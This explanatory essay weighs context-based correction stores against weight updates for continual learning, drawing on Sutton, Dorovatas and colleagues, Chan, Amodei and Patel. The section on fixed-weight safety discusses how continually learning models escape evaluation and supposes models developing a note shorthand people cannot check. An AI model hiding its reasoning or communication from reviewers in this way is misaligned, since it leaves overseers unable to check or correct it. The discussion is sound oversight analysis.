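In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and Javed work on, can cure catastrophic forgetting. Neither the guests nor the host is neutral, since Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, and Sequoia is a venture capital firm.

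Their argument is good evidence that something in the system has to keep changing, but not that the weights must, because a correction store also changes as the world does. To show that the weights must change, they would need cases where updated text isn't enough.

### Using both kinds of learning

Some researchers think systems should use both context and weight updates. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) proposes a system with three parts: a core model that holds general skills in its weights, a working memory that holds the current context, and a long-term memory that keeps facts and experiences between tasks. The system first stores new experience in long-term memory and retrieves it when relevant. Occasionally, when no one is using the system, it replays these memories and trains the useful part into the core model.

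The division exists because separate records are easy to change but don't generalize much by themselves, while weights generalize well but are hard to change without damaging other things the model has learned.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that long contexts have familiar problems of cost, length and retrieval, and that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental shifts in its data. They also argue that updating weights is costly, can cause forgetting and requires careful tuning each time. Training rarely, with the old records still available, should reduce these problems, though they acknowledge that it won't remove them.

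Many of the researchers behind the proposal work on continual learning, and their conclusion implies that such research is still needed. They also present a framework rather than a working system, so the proposal depends on its hardest step, moving memories into the weights without losing much. Experience Distillation did something similar on coding tasks and games, but did not test whether the model kept its older skills.

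In a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan gives another reason to combine in-context learning with weight updates rather than replace them. If the context helps a model identify the task, training can target its weight changes to that task and interfere less with others.

All of this assumes that changing a deployed model's weights is difficult, which may not last. Downes (2026) discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. The researchers gave a language model a broken version of itself to repair, and the results improved with model size. Downes, who writes about learning technology, thinks people may one day see the paper as a turning point. But repairing a fault is easier to check than learning a job, because there is no intact version to compare with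 when a model learns a job.

### Is a model with fixed weights safer?

The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* calls Patel "remarkably obsessed with continual learning" and notes that he and Amodei hardly discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Amodei connected continual learning to alignment that same month in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat.

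He told Douthat that alignment is easier today because agents don't learn continuously. Millions of copies may meet a huge range of situations, but they all have the same weights, as if they were the same person. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, but he doubted that it is necessary and suggested that forgoing it might be one way to keep AI systems safe. He said an international treaty might rule it out, and although he had doubts about treaties, this kind didn't seem "dead on arrival".

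This is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel about Anthropic's own work on continual learning. One possible explanation is that a company may be willing to give up a useful ability only if its competitors do too, and a treaty would be meant to ensure that they do.

There is also a safety case for learning, because a system that can't learn keeps its faults until someone trains a new version. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that stored user corrections can reduce a model's false statements, and that a system that cites its memories is easier to explain. But these benefits come from memory outside the weights, so they don't count against Amodei's suggestion.

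Chan sees a problem with large numbers of agents that keep learning, because many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static model. If the model changes after the test, the results may no longer apply to it.

A changing prompt seems to avoid only part of this problem. Testing the model with an empty correction store shows how the system behaves before it receives any corrections, and every later correction can change that behavior. In the cancer-trial system, a single learned rule caused performance to collapse on one class of questions, without any change to the weights. Dorovatas and colleagues also warn that long contexts can alter a model's behavior unpredictably.

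Testing every possible prompt is impossible, since software that retrieves 16 corrections from a store of 1,000 can choose them in more than 10³⁴ ways, ignoring order. Users already send models an endless variety of prompts, but a bad entry in a store lasts and can affect thousands of cases in the same direction before anyone notices.

Fixed weights still make models easier to evaluate. If 10,000 firms each had a model that updated its weights every night, evaluators would face 10,000 new models a day. With fixed weights, they can study one model closely, and each firm can rerun a set of test cases whenever its store of notes changes. But if developers train models to write the shortest notes that work, the notes might turn into a shorthand that only models understand, and people would no longer be able to check them. Nobody seems to have measured how much safer a fixed model with a changing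 store is than a model that updates its weights.

### Positions since February

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This fits what he told Patel, since models have apparently made a lot of progress in one demanding job, AI development, without learning it as an employee would. He has become much more worried about speed and now wants companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities.

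Amodei doesn't seem to have turned his remark to Douthat into a proposal. The essay's three steps are evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and global coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors. Neither list includes continual learning. But the evaluators would examine how a model is trained as well as the finished model, and a system that never stops learning would need similar checks on its training.

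Patel has become more confident about where AI is heading, but his view of what models lack has not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from late November, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. He still says that missing learning abilities limit models' productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

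### Facts and definitions

Some of these disputes are about how to define continual learning, so no experiment could settle them. Suppose an assistant saves a user's favorite color in a database and looks it up a year later. Everyone expects this to work, but whether it counts as continual learning depends on whether the definition is strict or broad. Epoch AI deliberately uses a broad definition because it cares whether models keep acting on new information, not how they do it.

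Other disputes are factual, because the two sides expect different results from the same test. They disagree about whether a frozen model could extend a new field after reading a textbook on it, and whether performance will stay as good at 15 million tokens. Patel's video editor is another test. He asked when he would be as happy with an AI editor that had worked with him for six months as with a human who had. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called more like a 50/50 hunch, and was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten.

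Anthropic is pursuing both longer contexts and continual learning, so an AI editor that satisfied Patel might have learned his tastes through its prompt, its weights or both. Its success would be evidence that context can replace continual learning only if its weights had stayed fixed for those six months.
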